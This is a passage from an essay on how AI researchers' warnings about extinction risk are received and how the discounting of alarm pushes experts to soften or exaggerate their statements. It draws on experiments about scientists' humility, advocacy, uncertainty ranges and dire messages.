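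Koetke and colleagues repeated the experiment, first with a description of a psychologist and then with one of a climate scientist, and participants again trusted the humble expert more than the arrogant one. Of those who read about the humble climate scientist, 36 per cent asked for information about eating more plants, compared with 21 per cent of those who read about the arrogant one.

Readers in these experiments learned about the scientist's manner from somebody else. That is more like hearing a critic call Coxon grandiose than reading Coxon, so the label alone may cause some of the loss of trust. In a fifth experiment, 679 people read the scientist's own words in an interview about taking breaks from social media. Depending on the version, the scientist showed personal humility, for example by admitting to a change of mind, or described the limits of the study's methods, or the limits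 of its results, or did none of these. No version clearly raised trust, and describing either kind of limit made readers believe the research less.

Trust in that scientist was already above six out of seven in every version, which left little room for it to rise. Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, so an AI expert might gain more trust by showing humility. But none of these invented scientists was warning of a disaster, and readers may want more assurance from someone who is.

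### Aggression, advocacy and activism

For *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), Lukas König and Regina Jucks had participants watch a scientific debate in which one speaker, introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist, used neutral or aggressive language. Participants trusted the speaker less and found his information less credible when he was aggressive. This applies to an AI expert who insults opponents, but it is less relevant to Hubinger, who said something frightening without attacking anyone.

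A scientist can also lose credibility by recommending a policy. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist that ranged from a summary of findings to a call for a particular policy. Only calling for more nuclear power plants clearly lowered his credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns, but not when they also recommended regulation. If the same is true of AI experts, Coxon risked less credibility by describing his fear than by suggesting a temporary ban on improving models.

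Thürmer and colleagues then tested activism itself. In their first study, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and one who gave public lectures. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist arrested for helping to block a railway with one who taught and organised lectures. The arrested scientist lost credibility, but had also urged people "to take drastic action", so some of the loss may have come from the alarmed language rather than the arrest.

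The table gives the main results of both sets of experiments in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. Thürmer and colleagues report their figures in this form, while those for Koetke and colleagues are calculated from the averages they report.

| Difference between the scientists | Trust in the scientist | Belief in what the scientist says |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague describes arrogance instead of humility | −0.9 to −1.2 | About −0.3 |
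| Shows personal humility | No clear change | No clear change |
| Describes the limits of the methods | No clear change | −0.4 |
| Describes the limits of the results | No clear change | −0.5 |
| Attends rallies instead of giving public lectures | −0.15 (competence) | No clear change |
| Blocks a railway instead of teaching | −0.6 (expertise) | −0.5 |

Arrogance damaged the scientist's standing about three times as much as it damaged belief in the finding. Admitting limits lowered belief in the finding but did not affect the scientist's standing. That loss of belief is a poor reason to hide the limits, since readers should believe a study less when they learn it is weaker than it looked. An AI expert who explains what a ten per cent estimate leaves out should expect some listeners, rightly, to take the number less seriously.

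Speakers can also damage trust in their colleagues. People who read about the arrested scientist trusted the research field as a whole a quarter of a standard deviation less. *Nature* caused a similar loss when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated American scientists in general as slightly less informed and slightly more biased. How an AI researcher speaks therefore puts other researchers' credibility at risk too, particularly if the danger becomes a partisan issue.

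### Ranges and dire messages

Koetke's scientists described their doubts in words, but an expert can also express doubt as a numerical range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. They used short news texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change, and expressed uncertainty either in words or as a range. Ranges had little effect on trust, while a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it somewhat more. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people Covid-19 statistics with or without a range. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

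Averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in several studies of environmental health risks, 25 to 49 per cent of people took a numerical range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Hubinger could probably have replaced "more than ten per cent" with a range and lost little trust. But the ranges in these experiments were for statistics that somebody had collected, whereas a P(doom) is a judgement. Most readers would conclude from a range of 1 to 50 per cent that the expert doesn't know, and they would be right. Hinton's "Nobody knows how to estimate it" is closer to the vague statements that did more harm, although it may have been the most truthful thing he could say.

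The experiment most often cited against frightening messages is in Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Students read an article about global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. Those who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending. A second study, which used videos and prompted some participants to think of the world as fair, gave a similar result. Both studies were small, with fewer than 100 people each. They also compared despairing messages with hopeful ones, so they offer little evidence about a speaker who states a grave danger and then offers a remedy.

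A much larger project, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach used gloomy facts to provoke negative emotions, though the project didn't repeat Feinberg and Willer's test of belief in a fair world. This approach did more than any other to make people share information about climate change. None of the 11 made people work harder at a task that paid for planting trees, and several made them work less. A dire warning about AI might likewise spread widely without making anyone do much. The comparison is loose, because most people in these studies had heard about climate change for years, while many of Coxon's readers were seeing his argument for the first time.

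### How discounting changes what experts say

These experiments take the expert's words as given and measure the audience's response. Experts can anticipate that response, and adjust.

If listeners discount alarm, experts who sound alarmed lose credibility. The harm is greatest for experts who need people to believe them about other things, such as a scientist who advises a government. A worried adviser may therefore say only that AI "poses risks that deserve careful attention". Unworried experts say the same and mean no more than that, so listeners can no longer tell which experts are worried.

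For example, suppose 40 of 100 experts are seriously worried about AI, and five of the other 60 sound alarmed anyway because they enjoy attention. The table shows what listeners hear as more of the worried experts soften their words.

| Behaviour of the 40 worried experts | Alarming statements | Share from worried experts | Mild statements | Share from worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speak plainly | 45 | 89% | 55 | 0% |
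| 30 soften their words | 15 | 67% | 85 | 35% |
| All soften their words | 5 | 0% | 95 | 42% |

When every expert speaks plainly, a listener can learn a lot from one statement. An alarming statement raises the chance that the expert is worried from 40 per cent to 89, and a mild one lowers it to zero. After 30 of the worried experts soften their words, a mild statement lowers the chance only to 35 per cent. A listener who took every statement literally would then think that 15 experts were worried when 40 were.

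Alarming statements have also become less reliable, because the five attention-seekers are now a third of the people who make them. Listeners are right to discount alarm more heavily in response, but this gives the last ten plain speakers a reason to soften their statements too. In the bottom row, every alarm is false and listeners are right to ignore them all, but they still cannot tell which of the other 95 experts are afraid.

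If people discount warnings that sound grandiose, careful experts may stop sounding alarmed while careless ones carry on. A grandiose manner then becomes a sign of error, even if it wasn't one before, and this justifies the discounting. The economist Stephen Morris analysed a similar problem in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, an honest adviser who wants people to keep listening may avoid saying whatever a biased adviser would say, even when it is true, and the advice can end up carrying no information.

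Real listeners can also find out who is worried by noticing who resigns, or by learning that "extreme caution" is strong language for a chief scientist. The loss falls mainly on people outside the field, who hear the words without knowing how the speaker usually talks.

### Private fear and public restraint

Coxon describes this kind of softening when he claims that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but admit to fear in private. Other insiders partly confirm his claim in *How talk in AI companies is increasingly turning to doomsday*, a September 2026 *New York Times* report that drew on a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that he "took the group chat public".

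Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". That is the motive in the example above. He saw "a bit of a dam break" after Coxon's thread, when employees such as Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote publicly that they feared AI would kill everyone. One would expect this if each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they already held once they see others reveal it.

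But experts have other reasons for mild language, and these are hard to separate from a fear of sounding grandiose. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned a fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40 per cent a fear of losing equity. The question covered worries as ordinary as an inaccurate product, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't show how many people hide a fear of extinction. But the answers suggest that employers and money keep people quiet at least as much as sceptical listeners do.

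Altman's statements show that a change of wording can be hard to interpret. In 2015 he feared for humanity's survival. In a 2023 blog post, as head of a large company, he wrote that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". He may have softened his language to sound sensible, to reassure investors, or because his opinion had changed. But he also signed that year's statement on extinction, so he can't have been very worried about using the word "extinction".

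Climate science offers a longer record, with predictions that have since been checked. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed such checks in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They found that climate scientists had underestimated several effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them, although critics had often accused them of alarmism. The underestimates were particularly common in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it partly to scientific norms such as restraint, moderation and dispassion, which make scientists suspicious of their own dramatic results.

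The panel's 2007 report shows how caution can lower a forecast. It projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists could not yet model them well. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers would remember only the numbers, which in effect counted those changes as zero. An AI expert who declines to estimate the chance of extinction takes the same risk, since some listeners will assume the chance is small.

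An underestimate doesn't prove that anyone was afraid to sound dramatic. Scientists can also underestimate because their models are incomplete, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress even though they had every reason to be accurate. Climate scientists could also correct their projections by comparing them with measurements, but AI researchers have no series of measurements that would show whether restraint has led them to understate the danger of extinction.

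### The rewards for sounding alarmed

Experts who want attention face the opposite temptation, to sound alarming. The website Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) and found that each extra negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3 per cent. Editors who know this will prefer the frightening sentence in an interview, and a researcher who wants coverage can learn to supply it.

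Coxon's reach looks like an example. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), compares his first post with those of two researchers who had resigned before him. By its count, Coxon's post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, was far more senior and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but his announcement reached 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about one million. Fortune counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior or better-credentialed people had said much the same as Coxon.

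Leike's complaint was milder than "gambling with our lives", but the two cases also differ in other ways. paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because colleagues who still worked at the labs confirmed it. The *Wall Street Journal* also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Either could explain much of the gap.

In *How publics in South Africa and Germany view visible scientists*, some people said they distrusted well-known scientists precisely because they were well known. One respondent trusted only those who "bluntly tell the truth" even when politicians dislike it. Viewers could therefore disagree about whether an expert who speaks bluntly on television is honest or vain.

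Rewarding experts for sounding alarmed makes their warnings less informative, just as penalising them does. Suppose that all 40 worried experts in the earlier example speak plainly, but that 30 of the 60 unworried ones now sound alarmed to get attention. Listeners hear 70 alarms, and only 57 per cent of them come from worried experts, compared with 89 per cent before. The two pressures can operate together, because they affect different people. If experts who guard their reputations soften their words while those who want an audience exaggerate, listeners will hear the most alarm from people who have given the risk the least thought.

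Anonymous surveys reduce both pressures, since nobody gains fame or loses credibility by answering. Researchers could measure the pressures by asking frontier lab employees for their estimates, after telling a random half that their names would appear beside their answers. Lower estimates from the named half would support Coxon's account of what executives do. If the averages matched, researchers would still need to compare how widely the answers varied, because cautious employees might have lowered their estimates while others raised theirs.
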